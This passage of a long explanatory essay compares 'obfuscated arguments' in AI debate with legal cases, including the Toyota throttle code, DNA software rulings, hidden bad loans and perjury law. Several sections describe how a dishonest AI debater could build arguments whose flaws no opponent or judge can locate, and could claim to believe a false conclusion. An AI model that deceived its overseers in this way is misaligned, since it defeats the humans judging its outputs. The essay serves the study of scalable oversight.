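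AI is probably responsible for much of the increase, though the evidence is indirect. The growth is concentrated in cases that depend on standard documents, such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* cites research in which the share of self-represented complaints with signs of AI-generated text rose from almost zero in 2019 to more than 18% in 2026. If 18% of the 2025 suits had such signs, about 7,500 suits did, which is roughly half of the increase since 2023. The rest of the increase may include AI-written complaints that nobody could identify as such, or may have other causes.

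Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, has called the surge "an existential threat to the federal courts". 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* quotes Shah and Levy's warning that cheap filings could overwhelm a system that requires human judgment at every stage. The filings are a burden because somebody has to read them, but they do not seem hard to answer. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says people without lawyers still very rarely win, and some data suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often than others.

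Shah and Levy did not find the same growth in more complex cases, such as patent and product liability suits, so there is little sign yet that AI has made complex litigation more obscure. AI has also made documents cheaper to review. The sewerage district's software discarded more than 97% of its 8 million documents, and a party with good software of this kind has less to fear from a document dump.

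### A flaw the judge cannot follow

Now suppose the shop's lawyers have found the email and their engineer has traced the double charges to one faulty function. The engineer explains this in court, and the supplier's expert denies it. The jurors understand neither of them but still have to decide whom to believe.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested what jurors do in this position. They showed 54 adults an hour-long video of an invented trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on exposure to PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Both sides accepted that he had been exposed, so they disputed only whether PCBs had caused his cancer. A biochemist testified that they had, and an epidemiologist testified for the defendant company.

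The researchers made four versions of the biochemist's testimony by varying his language and his credentials. He used either technical terms such as "hepatomegaly" or plain ones such as "liver disease", and four graduate students in molecular biology agreed that the technical and plain versions contained equivalent information. He had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or a more modest career. The company's expert was always highly qualified and hard to follow. After watching one version, each participant gave a verdict and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer.

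| The worker's expert | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials helped the expert a lot when his testimony was technical but gave him no advantage when it was plain. Participants seemed to prefer the less qualified expert in the plain version, but that could be due to chance. Technical language also helped the highly qualified expert. With the same evidence, participants' average estimate was 53% when he spoke plainly and 96% when he used jargon.

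The groups had only 12 to 16 people each. Cooper and colleagues reported that the gap between 91% and 64% would be very unlikely to arise by chance, with a p-value of 0.001. But those percentages correspond to about 11 of 12 people and 10 of 16, and the same test gives a p-value of nearly 0.2 for those counts. The probability estimates are better evidence for the effect of credentials. Participants also remembered the testimony fairly well, averaging 7.27 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz, so they seem to have had trouble judging the evidence rather than remembering it.

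The video contained no cross-examination, so the study didn't test whether participants would miss a flaw that was shown to them. The psychologist Margaret Kovera and her colleagues came closer to the shop's problem by planting flaws in expert evidence, work she reviews in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one study, judges were as willing to admit testimony based on badly designed research as testimony based on sound research. Lawyers who read the same material did no better. Whether or not the research was sound, 95% of them said they would try to exclude the expert, and they rarely planned to ask about the actual faults.

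Those lawyers could not find the flaw themselves, but that does not make the testimony an obfuscated argument. One of the planted flaws was a missing control group, so the study had nobody to compare its subjects with. Researchers learn to look for this early in their training, so a party can find the flaw by hiring a researcher.

Pointing out the flaw to jurors helped only sometimes. A well-informed cross-examination helped them notice a missing control group, but did not help them notice that a psychological test gave unreliable results. When a second expert criticised the first, jurors tended to doubt both. This is bad for completeness, because a dishonest critic may make jurors doubt an honest expert. Jurors did better when the second expert used a visual demonstration to explain the flaws and why they undermined the first expert's conclusions.

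### Judges of AI debate get confused too

In the October 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate helped the human judges, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The researchers had chosen them so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The debates were short, so long arguments with untraceable flaws probably don't explain the remaining errors. More likely, many judges read a correct argument and an incorrect one and could not tell which was which, though some honest debaters may have argued badly.

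Cooper and colleagues wondered whether jurors would rely less on credentials after talking to one another. Carro and colleagues did not test credentials, but their results suggest that discussion may do little for accuracy. After reading a debate, some of their judges discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining judges' separate votes, with more weight given to more confident judges, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confidence was generally a useful signal, as 75% of people's judgments made with at least 85% confidence were correct, but these were only about a quarter of the total.

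Some AI judges became less accurate after reading a debate. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%; it is a small model. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the general topic, its accuracy on the specific question fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while a copy instructed to hold the true belief improved from 91.4% to 93.4%. Because both copies read the same debates, the honest debater's argument was equally strong in both cases, and only the judge's starting belief differed.

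Confusing the judge can lead to the same verdict as an obfuscated argument. The fourth condition may well hold, since the judge can't tell the bad argument from a good one. But testimony fails the third condition if the opponent has already found its flaw and only needs a way to explain it.

In principle, an honest debater in AI debate can remedy this by narrowing the dispute to the claim they know is false. Kovera's visual demonstration similarly helped jurors by taking them through the flaw step by step. Both remedies require someone to know where the flaw is, so neither is available against an obfuscated argument.

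The distinction is less clear when the explanation of a flaw is long and fragile. Suppose the shop's engineer needs forty inferences from server logs to show that the function is faulty, and any of them could be wrong. The supplier can then reply that at least one of the forty must be wrong, and the judge has no easy way to tell whether that is true.

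## Court cases where nobody could find the flaw

In the hardest version of the shop's lawsuit, both sides' engineers have all the code and all the time the court allows, but nobody can find the faulty step. The closest real disputes are also about software, including lawsuits over possible hidden errors in Toyota's throttle software and court challenges to programs that interpret DNA. A program's output is like the conclusion of a long argument because it can be trusted only if the operations behind it work, and anyone who relies on that output in court is vouching for all of them. Outside the courts, theorists have used a mathematical model to describe how a seller of mortgage securities could hide bad loans from every buyer. The model shows more precisely what it means for a flaw to be too hard to find.

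### Toyota's throttle software

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical linkage between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls engine power, with sensors, a motor and software. Some owners reported that their cars had sped up on their own. In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to the design and the source code and examined six cars whose owners had complained.

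NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle without recording a fault. The first required two separate electrical faults in the pedal sensors, each within a narrow range and in the right order. NASA's engineers found one such fault in an owner's pedal, where a tiny crystal of tin had grown between two contacts, but warranty records showed no sign that pairs of faults were occurring on the road. The second was a software malfunction that the car's monitoring system missed. The engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a malfunction, with the help of automated tools, and found none.

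NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that owners had described, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out that caution when he said in a department statement, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

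The plaintiffs' experts in later lawsuits did get to read the code. One suit concerned Ida St. John, who was 83 when her 2005 Camry crashed in Georgia in April 2009. *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out* (Fisk and Callahan, 2013) reports that the crash severely injured her. She testified that she had stopped at a stop sign, and that the car accelerated when she took her foot off the brake, without her touching the accelerator. Toyota argued that she might have pressed the wrong pedal. After her death, which her family did not blame on the crash, her grandson continued the case.

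Michael Barr, the family's software expert, submitted a report in April 2013 with thirteen chapters on alleged defects. He believed at least one of the software's tasks had stopped running, which left the throttle open and unresponsive. About a month later, the family's experts found a more specific problem, which they called the Full Throttle Bug. A routine that should have kept the throttle angle within safe limits could, in certain circumstances, ignore the calculated angle and open the throttle to 84 degrees. One of the experts said this required a low voltage and a particular setting of the car's "limp home" mode, but he could not remember which setting.

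Barr's full report on the bug arrived on August 1, after the deadline for expert evidence. Judge James Selna of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California excluded it in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc.* (2013). He sympathised with experts who had to review "millions of lines of code", but said the size of the task did not excuse the delay.

In October, Selna decided which claims could go to a jury. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing*, he also excluded testimony about the Full Throttle Bug because the experts could have tested it but had not. He still let the family argue that the car's design was defective and that Toyota had failed to warn drivers. Under Georgia law, they did not have to identify one precise defect if the evidence showed a malfunction and the car could not record its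 own failures. Claims Journal (2013) quotes Selna's finding that the evidence "would allow a reasonable jury to find in" the grandson's favor.

The case partly matches the four conditions. Both sides' experts could read the code, but the car had kept no record of what the software did at the stop sign, so nobody could check that part of the argument. If St. John was right about where her foot was, she knew that something had gone wrong in the car, whatever the code appeared to show. Barnes similarly knew from conservation of energy that the argument about the two pipes was wrong. But a driver who presses the wrong pedal will also believe that the car accelerated on its own, and the family's lawyers had only St. John's word about where her foot was.

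If the Full Throttle Bug is real and can open the throttle as Barr described, a determined search found the flaw four years after the crash. If not, the software may have had no flaw at all. Selna did not have to decide who was right, because his task was to rule on what the jury could hear.

Road tests would hardly have helped him. NASA estimated that owners of all makes reported unintended acceleration about once every 1.4 billion miles. A thousand test cars, each driven 14,000 miles a year, would take a century on average to produce one such report.

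### DNA software and the TrueAllele code

A gun or a ski mask may carry tiny amounts of DNA from several people, and an analyst often cannot separate them by eye, so some laboratories use programs that test huge numbers of possible combinations to find which best explain the data. The programs produce a likelihood ratio. A ratio of a million means that the DNA evidence is a million times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. The jury hears that number but has no way to check the calculation.

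In 2017, two gunmen fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Traditional DNA analysis linked Corey Pickett to a ski mask that police found nearby, but could not interpret the samples from the guns. A program called TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of the DNA on a revolver. His lawyers asked to see its source code, but Cybergenetics, the company that made it, refused to release the code on the lawyers' terms because it was a trade secret.

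Mark Perlin, who co-founded the company, argued against disclosing the program's code. He said it had about 170,000 lines and that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read it all. The company offered to let an expert inspect the code, but only under supervision and on camera, with handwritten notes and an automatic $1 million fine for any breach of the agreement. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ordered the company to provide the code under a protective order, which would keep it from competitors. Until then, the argument linking Pickett to the revolver did not meet the condition that every step be open to the opponent.

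Perlin's estimate overstates how hard it is to search a program. It is based on one person working about 2,000 hours a year, so ten people could do the same reading in about ten months. At ten lines an hour, one reader would have needed fourteen years to get through the Toyota code that NASA searched, but a team with automated tools finished the whole investigation in less than a year.

Reviewers have also found errors in similar software once they could read it. The appellate judges cited a breathalyser and the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program. New York City had used the DNA program in thousands of prosecutions before a 2017 review showed that it did not work as intended. According to the advocacy group Upturn, whose submission the Appellate Division summarised, a reviewer named Nathan Adams found that the program did not implement the methods described in its validation studies.

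In another way, counting lines makes the search look too easy, because each line may be correct on its own while the program fails under a rare combination of conditions, as Barr said Toyota's software did. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions can combine in about a billion ways, and each extra condition doubles that number. This growth is much more like that of an obfuscated argument, which doubles with each round of splitting, than that of a document dump. Testers do not have to try every combination, because most conditions do not interact, but they may not know in advance which ones do.

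### The STRmix code and the Caneiro ruling

In a later New Jersey case, prosecutors charged Paul Caneiro with murdering a family of four in November 2018. Two laboratories analysed DNA evidence with versions of a program called STRmix, and the defence had the program's code from the start of the dispute over its reliability. Caneiro's lawyers asked Judge Marc Lemieux to exclude the results, and he heard twelve days of testimony and argument.

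None of the defence experts searched the code thoroughly. Adams, who had found the errors in New York's program, had three days to examine one version. He could not build a working copy, so he could not confirm that the code he examined was the version used in the case. He said he had raised the problem with a lawyer for the program's developer, but Lemieux found that he had not asked the developer for help, either during the examination or in the eight months before the developer read his report. A second expert, Paul Martin, looked over the code of both versions and thought it was professionally written, but he was not looking for bugs. A third, Mats Heimdahl, based his criticism on the program's documents.

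Caneiro's lawyers said in the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) that a review of this kind could not show that the code was free of flaws. A full independent check can take up to half of a program's development budget, more than their office could spend on one case. Adams had declined to review the newer version because he felt that people kept citing his earlier, restricted reviews as evidence that the program was reliable.

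The prosecution relied mainly on known-answer tests, in which laboratories ran STRmix on DNA mixtures they had made themselves. *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office, 2025) cites validation by 89 laboratory systems and more than 9 billion comparisons with people known not to have contributed to the mixture. John Buckleton, one of the program's developers, testified that he had no evidence of STRmix ever strongly linking someone to a sample by mistake.

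The defence made two good objections to these tests. One was that success on many samples does not guarantee success on the next. Heimdahl contrasted software with a boatyard crane. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can also lift 10, but the program that tracks the boats might work for months and then fail on a red boat or an owner with a long name.

The other objection was that the tests mostly checked whether the program's results favored the right conclusion. If a person's DNA is in a mixture, likelihood ratios of 10,000 and 100,000 both count as correct, and there is no independently known figure to compare them with. A programming error could therefore overstate the strength of the evidence tenfold and still pass the test. This matters because a jury hears the number. The objection matters less for the worst error, a high ratio for someone whose DNA is not in the mixture, because the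 tests can detect that directly.

Lemieux admitted the DNA evidence in March 2025. He noted in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025) that no expert had found a critical flaw, and said it was "nothing more than speculation" to claim that hidden errors were likely. He also pointed out that STRmix and a traditional analysis had given consistent results for DNA on a pair of jeans from Caneiro's home.

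He wrote that tests on known samples had revealed every coding error found in STRmix so far. This conflicts with the Superior Court of New Jersey's ruling in Pickett's case, in which the appellate judges said that analysts had discovered errors in 2015 after STRmix had to reveal its source code. His claim is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the ruling, which credits a California criminologist with finding three errors by working through the program's calculations by hand. The criminologist may have been using known samples, but he found the errors by checking the individual steps. The New York program is a clearer example of a successful code review.

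Lemieux also wrote that failing to find errors has, at best, no bearing on whether they exist. That is nearly true of a three-day review by someone who could not run the program, but not of every search. Suppose someone thinks a program has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a search would have a 50% chance of finding such a flaw. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 33%. If the search had only a 5% chance of finding it, the chance of a flaw falls only to 49%. Barnes hopes for a debate procedure that can distinguish these situations, and the court in Caneiro's case also needed a way to distinguish them.

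The Caneiro dispute is a weaker example of obfuscation than it first appears. The defence had most of the relevant material, but nobody searched it well enough to show that a flaw would be hard to find. An innocent defendant would know that he had not committed the murders, but he could not infer from this that the program had misread a sample, because DNA can reach a person's clothes in innocent ways. The judge also had billions of test results, which gave him a reason to trust the program without anyone reading its code, though they could not rule out every error. An obfuscated argument would not provide such a reason.

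### Bad loans that buyers cannot detect

In any of the software cases, a better search might have found the flaw. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a flaw that no feasible search by a real buyer would find, provided that a standard assumption in computer science is correct.

In their model, a seller owns many groups of similar loans, such as mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some groups are "lemons", in which every loan will default. In the rest, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting. The seller knows which groups are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The seller distributes the loans among many pools. For each pool, the seller sells a product that pays out unless too many of the pool's loans default.

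If the seller mixes the loans at random, the lemons spread out and do little damage. But the seller can secretly put extra lemons into some pools. Suppose a pool has 100 ordinary loans and its product fails if more than 60 default. On average 50 will, and the chance of more than 60 is about 2%. Replacing ten ordinary loans with lemons raises that chance to about 12%, so a buyer who does not notice will pay too much.

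To find the tampering, a buyer has to look for a set of loan groups that turns up too often in the same set of pools. Any one pool looks normal, because the buyer cannot see which of its loans are lemons, and random mixing also produces some uneven pools. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set, but with 200 groups, 20 of them lemons, there are more than 10<sup>27</sup> sets. Cleverer methods can avoid some of this work, but Arora and colleagues show that the task is equivalent to finding an unusually dense cluster hidden in a network. Computer scientists believe this is infeasible when the network is large and the cluster is well hidden.

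Honest sellers seem to have no simple way to prove that they haven't tampered with a set of pools, so a cautious buyer would have to turn down honest and dishonest sellers alike. A judge in AI debate faces the same choice between soundness and completeness. However, Arora and colleagues found that sellers in their simple model could design tamper-resistant products, which would avoid the need to detect tampering.

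The buyers' position closely resembles that of a judge who cannot tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one. But the seller knows where the lemons are, so this is concealment, not obfuscation. Even when all the pools are public, the information about which loans are bad remains private. Questioning the seller under oath or obtaining the seller's records might expose the scheme. The buyer also doesn't know at the start that the seller's claim is false.

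| Case | Is every step open to the opponent? | Does the opponent know the conclusion is false? | Is the flaw beyond both sides? | Is the judge unable to tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. John and Toyota | Mostly, but the car kept no record | Only if the driver was right about the pedal | Doubtful, as experts named a bug but did not test it | Yes |
| Pickett and TrueAllele | Not before the disclosure order | Unclear | Unknown, as no outsider had read the code | Yes, without the code |
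| Caneiro and STRmix | Mostly, with limits on the review | No, experts only thought errors likely | Unknown, as nobody completed a search | Partly, as known-answer tests helped |
| Arora and colleagues' model | The pools are, but not which loans are bad | No | No, the seller knows | Yes |

### Could any of these be a genuine match?

St. John's case is the best candidate. If her foot was off the accelerator and the software opened the throttle, she would have known that the car was at fault. NASA's engineers searched the code with full access and found no path to such a failure. Toyota's own engineers may have been unable to find one either. A judge who read NASA's report would have seen a long, careful argument that the software was an unlikely cause, with no visible error. On these assumptions, except for the missing record of what happened in the car, the dispute met all four conditions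 until the family's experts found the Full Throttle Bug in May 2013.

Something similar could plausibly happen with DNA software. A program reports strong evidence of a man's DNA on a gun he has never been near. He has good reason to think the result is wrong, perhaps because he was abroad when someone bought the gun and has never met its owner. His experts spend a year examining the code without finding an error, and the company's programmers don't know of one either. The court would see much the same evidence if the program were right.

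These examples show that a lawsuit can meet the conditions, but not that either real lawsuit did, because each example assumes the fact that the court was trying to establish. Caneiro's experts did not know whether STRmix had given a wrong answer in his case. They thought it probably contained errors somewhere, as most large programs do, but an error in one part of a program may not affect a given result. His lawyers at the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender also did not claim to know whether certain compromises in the program's design were mistakes.

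This kind of suspicion is of little use to a judge, because anyone can suspect a complicated argument. It also doesn't meet the second condition, which distinguishes obfuscation from shared ignorance.

Nobody built these programs to hide a flaw. A dishonest debater following Barnes and Christiano's method chooses each sub-claim so that an opponent can only guess which half is wrong, but Toyota's programmers had no reason to spread the risk of error evenly through their code. Reviewers could start with the parts that control the throttle. The routine that the family's experts eventually singled out was an obvious place to look because it was meant to keep the throttle within limits. Most programs offer similar clues, such as named functions and documented purposes, and a good reviewer has seen the same kinds of mistakes before.

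This makes an unfindable flaw less likely in ordinary software than in a deliberately constructed argument, but still possible. None of the four conditions requires anyone to intend to hide anything, and badly organised code can conceal an error by accident. AI debate may also create a pressure that carmakers do not face. If training rewards a debater whenever its opponent cannot point to an error, it can favour arguments with untraceable errors even if the debater doesn't intend to write them. The problem would therefore probably arise more often in AI debate than in real lawsuits, though nobody knows by how much.

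### What court records can show about frequency

Court records are a poor source for counting how often obfuscated arguments succeed in court, because many cases end without a decision about the disputed facts. In July 2013, for example, the court handling the Toyota litigation closed the claims for financial losses by approving a class settlement (*Final Judgment*, 2013). Such a settlement determines who gets paid, but neither its existence nor its size shows whether the software was faulty, since a company may settle a sound case to avoid the expense of a trial or a weak one to avoid losing.

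Rulings on evidence are more detailed, but judges can make them without deciding whether the software worked correctly on the occasion in question. Selna decided that a jury could consider the claims against Toyota, and Lemieux decided that STRmix was reliable enough for a jury to hear about. A verdict would come closer to settling whether the software worked, but it would also depend on the burden of proof and on how well each side presented its case, and there is usually no known correct answer to check it against.

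Even a perfect record of verdicts would not let a researcher identify the cases won by obfuscated arguments. If the record shows a flaw in an argument, someone found it, so the argument was not beyond the parties' ability to check. A successful obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody finds, leaves the same record as a long, correct one. Counting only the errors that came to light would therefore capture only cases that don't qualify, while counting every complaint about a hidden error would include many from losing parties with no better argument.

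Financial records have the same weakness. Arora and colleagues warned that it might be hard to confirm from historical data that sellers were exploiting buyers in the way their paper described. In some versions of their model, buyers could not prove that a seller had tampered with the pools even after the losses occurred. There was also no public record of each firm's trades in these products.

Errors discovered later are more informative. New York's DNA program shows that serious faults can persist through thousands of prosecutions, but defendants in most of those cases had no access to the code, so their failure to find the faults is weak evidence of how hard they were to find. Better evidence would come from programs that opposing experts had searched thoroughly without finding a flaw. If reviewers later re-examined those programs with better tools, the share with serious errors would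 give a minimum estimate of how often flaws survive a thorough search. That estimate would cover hidden flaws in general, and would apply to obfuscated arguments only if the losing side had also known at the time that the program was wrong.

The Toyota litigation could have provided a small piece of this evidence. The family's experts had named a routine, a voltage condition and the angle the throttle should jump to. Running that routine under those conditions would have shown whether they had found a flaw that NASA missed, but they had not done so when Selna ruled in October 2013.

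## Subpoenas, sworn testimony and perjury

The family's experts in the Toyota case had to look for a flaw in the code themselves. If one of Toyota's engineers had already known of a flaw, the family could have learned about it faster through testimony, because American courts can order people to answer questions under oath and punish them for lying. These powers help draw out what a person knows or believes, so they work well when someone is hiding a flaw but poorly when nobody has found it.

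### What subpoenas and depositions can reach

A subpoena, under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Rule 45. Subpoena*, can order a person to testify, hand over documents or objects they control, or let a party inspect a building. Lawyers can issue subpoenas themselves, including to people outside the lawsuit, so the shop could demand records from the bank that handled its payments. Anyone who disobeys without an adequate excuse may be held in contempt of court. A judge must cancel or change a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. If a subpoena would reveal a trade secret, the judge may cancel it or attach conditions, much as the appellate judges in Pickett's case put the TrueAllele code under a protective order.

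A deposition is a session before trial in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath while an officer records the answers. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally allows each side ten depositions of up to seven hours each. The witness's lawyer may object, but the witness usually has to answer anyway. A company must choose someone to testify for it about information "known or reasonably available to the organization", so the supplier can't send a manager who hasn't asked the engineers what they know. Each side may also send the other up to 25 written questions to answer under oath. If a party disobeys an order to answer, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved or even decide the whole case against it.

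These tools could expose the seller in Arora and colleagues' model, or the supplier if one of its engineers had noticed the double charges and kept quiet. But suppose the shop's lawyer asks the lead engineer which step in the supplier's argument is wrong, and she truthfully replies that she has looked for one and found nothing. Questioning her for seven more hours won't produce the answer. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party asked to admit a fact may also answer that it doesn't know, as long as it has made a reasonable inquiry and still can't tell whether the fact is true.

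Her testimony might still contain hints, since she may remember which parts of the code were hardest to write or had bugs before. But weak hints help little against an argument built by repeated splitting. In the earlier example with ten splits, an opponent who guesses at random reaches the false claim about 0.1% of the time. If hints raise the chance of choosing correctly at each split from 50% to 60%, the opponent still succeeds only about 0.6% of the time. At 90% per split, the opponent would succeed about 35% of the time, but to give hints that good, the witness would practically have to know where the flaw is.

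### What counts as perjury

The U.S. Code's *Perjury generally* (section 1621 of federal criminal law) applies to a person who has sworn to tell the truth and then wilfully states "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". A matter is material if it could affect the decision. The statement must also be false, according to the Congressional Research Service's (2024) overview of the federal perjury laws. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. A newer statute, section 1623, covers false statements in federal court and grand jury proceedings. It requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, and it drops a traditional rule that made prosecutors prove falsity with two witnesses. An honest mistake is not perjury under either section, even if it causes serious harm.

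A deliberately misleading answer may not be perjury either. The film producer Samuel Bronston ran a company that had 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. After the company sought protection from its creditors, a lawyer for one of them questioned him under oath. Study Buddy Pro's *Bronston v. United States* recounts that the lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also once held a personal Swiss account, and his answer suggested that he had not.

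A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). The justices accepted that his answer may have been a calculated evasion. But the statute covers stating something one believes to be false, and Bronston had only implied something false. The lawyer questioning him could have cleared up the matter with one more question. The justices also worried that honest witnesses, who often misunderstand questions, might be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them for what their answers seemed to imply.

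The ruling assumes that the lawyer will notice the gap and know what to ask next. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted testimony with fraud, where the law can punish someone for creating a false impression with true statements. A fraudster chooses what to say, while a witness answers a lawyer's questions. A debater in AI debate also chooses what to say, so a designer has less reason than the justices did to excuse misleading truths. Barnes and Christiano had to deal with dishonest debaters whose claims were each correct but misleading together. They added a question to each round about which side's answer was better given everything said in that round, so that the honest debater could attack the implication directly.

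Federal prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline* covers 62,097 federal cases from the 2025 fiscal year. The sentencing guideline for perjury was the main one in 13 of them and applied in 18 in total. Some of those cases may not have involved perjury, because the guideline also covers persuading others to lie and bribing witnesses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases -- Sentencing Issues*. TRAC's *Perjury generally*, from a data centre at Syracuse University, lists two new prosecutions and eight convictions under section 1621 alone in the 2026 fiscal year as of May.

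Judges can also punish lying without a separate perjury charge by giving a longer sentence to a defendant who obstructed justice. They did this to 1,355 people in 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, but that total includes many kinds of obstruction, and the increase applies only to people convicted of another crime. None of these figures measures how often witnesses lie, but they suggest that a witness in a civil suit like the shop's has little reason to expect prosecution. The oath may still influence people who take it seriously or overestimate the risk.

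### Twenty honest witnesses

Now suppose every witness takes the oath seriously. The supplier wants to prove a false claim, that its software cannot charge a customer twice. Nineteen engineers each wrote one part of the software, and each swears that their part meets its specification. A twentieth witness, who designed the whole system, swears that if all nineteen parts meet their specifications, no customer can be charged twice.

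If all twenty statements were true, the supplier's conclusion would be true. The conclusion is false, so at least one witness has sworn to something false. But each witness has studied their own part carefully and believes what they said, so none has committed perjury. The supplier's lawyer, who combines the statements in a closing speech, is not under oath.

The witnesses' confidence can be entirely reasonable. If each of the twenty statements independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 67%. A witness could therefore seriously doubt the conclusion while remaining 98% sure of their own statement.

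Learning that the conclusion is false would not change much. Each witness would then know that at least one of the twenty statements is wrong, but the chance that it is their own rises only from 2% to about 6%, so they could honestly swear to the same thing again. In the argument with 1,024 final claims, exactly one of them false, a witness who knew this could still be 99.9% sure of any particular claim. Even a perfect lie detector would not identify the false step, because no witness would be lying.

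### Making someone swear to the conclusion

The shop's lawyer could ask about the conclusion instead of the steps. She could make the supplier choose a representative and ask that person, under oath, whether the software can charge a customer twice. This is a good response to the example of the twenty witnesses, because a person who knows that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false cannot honestly swear to it, even if they can honestly swear to each step.

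If the representative knows that the conclusion is false and tells the truth, the supplier's argument fails even if no one has found the flaw in it. This could easily happen in a real lawsuit. An engineer may know from experience that such designs go wrong, but may have said nothing because everyone asked her only about her own part. So the lawyer benefits from asking about the conclusion as well as the steps.

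But the supplier's representative may sincerely believe that the software works, or have no firm opinion. She might say that twenty competent people checked the system and that she has no reason to doubt them. An oath has no effect on a side that is honestly mistaken, and the four conditions allow for this case because only the opponent has to know that the conclusion is false.

The remaining possibility is that the representative knows the conclusion is false and swears to it anyway. That is perjury, but a prosecutor would have to prove both that the software can charge customers twice and that she didn't believe her own answer. If the court had good evidence of the software fault, the shop would already be winning. An old email in which she admitted the fault would be evidence of both, but then the problem is a hidden document, which discovery might expose. Without such evidence, the threat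 of a perjury conviction depends on evidence emerging later.

AI debate is closest to this last possibility, because in Barnes and Christiano's account both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. If the judge asks the dishonest debater whether it believes its conclusion, it can say yes. Training could penalise that answer only if the judge knew it was a lie, and for that the judge would have to work out which debater is right. If developers could reliably tell when a model states something it does not believe, they could ask it the original question directly and would have much less need for a debate.

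### Two statements that cannot both be true

Section 1623(c) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lets prosecutors convict someone of perjury without specifying which statement was false, if the person knowingly made two sworn statements so inconsistent that one of them must be false. Both statements must be material, and the person must have made both within the time limit for bringing the charge. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases -- Sample Indictment -- 18 U.S.C. 1623*, a witness swears that he never knowingly received a loan from John Doe, then tells a grand jury that he did.

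The government does not have to prove which answer was the lie, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes in its guidance for prosecutors. It must still show that the two answers really contradict each other. In *United States v. Stoudemire* (2011), the defendant argued that the two statements could be reconciled, but the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions. A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that they believed each statement when they made it, for example because they had learned something in between.

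Bob, the honest debater, is in a similar position to these prosecutors when he faces an obfuscated argument. He knows that something Alice said is false but can't say what. A rule modelled on section 1623(c) would let him win by showing that her claims cannot all be true. Alice made every claim herself, whereas the twenty witnesses made one statement each.

Alice's claims do not contradict one another. All 1,024 of them could be true if the software were sound. They conflict only with the fact that the software is unsound, which is what the judge is trying to find out. Bob needs Alice to commit to a further claim that conflicts with the rest of her argument.

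In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, if the debater who denies that the number has factors also accepted that the primality test is reliable, the judge could see the contradiction without knowing the factors. That debater will therefore claim that the test's proof contains an error that can't be found, which leaves the judge no better able to decide between the debaters.

Refusing to accept a claim can hurt a debater's case, though. In the debate about the two water pipes, the honest debater could ask whether energy is conserved. A judge would be suspicious of anyone who said no. If the dishonest debater said yes, the honest debater could try to show that the rest of the argument would allow a perpetual motion machine. The rule would therefore help most when the honest debater has a short independent argument and needs a way to use it against the dishonest debater's long one.

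One of Barnes and Christiano's debate rules does something similar with probabilities. When two claims depend on each other, a debater gives the probability of the second assuming the first is true. Suppose Alice claims that A is true and that A implies her false conclusion, F. Bob doesn't know which claim is wrong, but he can say that A is 50% likely and that, if A is true, the second claim has a 0% chance of being true. This lets him state exactly what he knows without treating the two claims as independent.

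But Bob still cannot prove it. If A is true, the claim that A implies F is equivalent to F, so the debaters are back to arguing about the original conclusion. Alice can split it again, and Bob is no closer to a claim that the judge can check.

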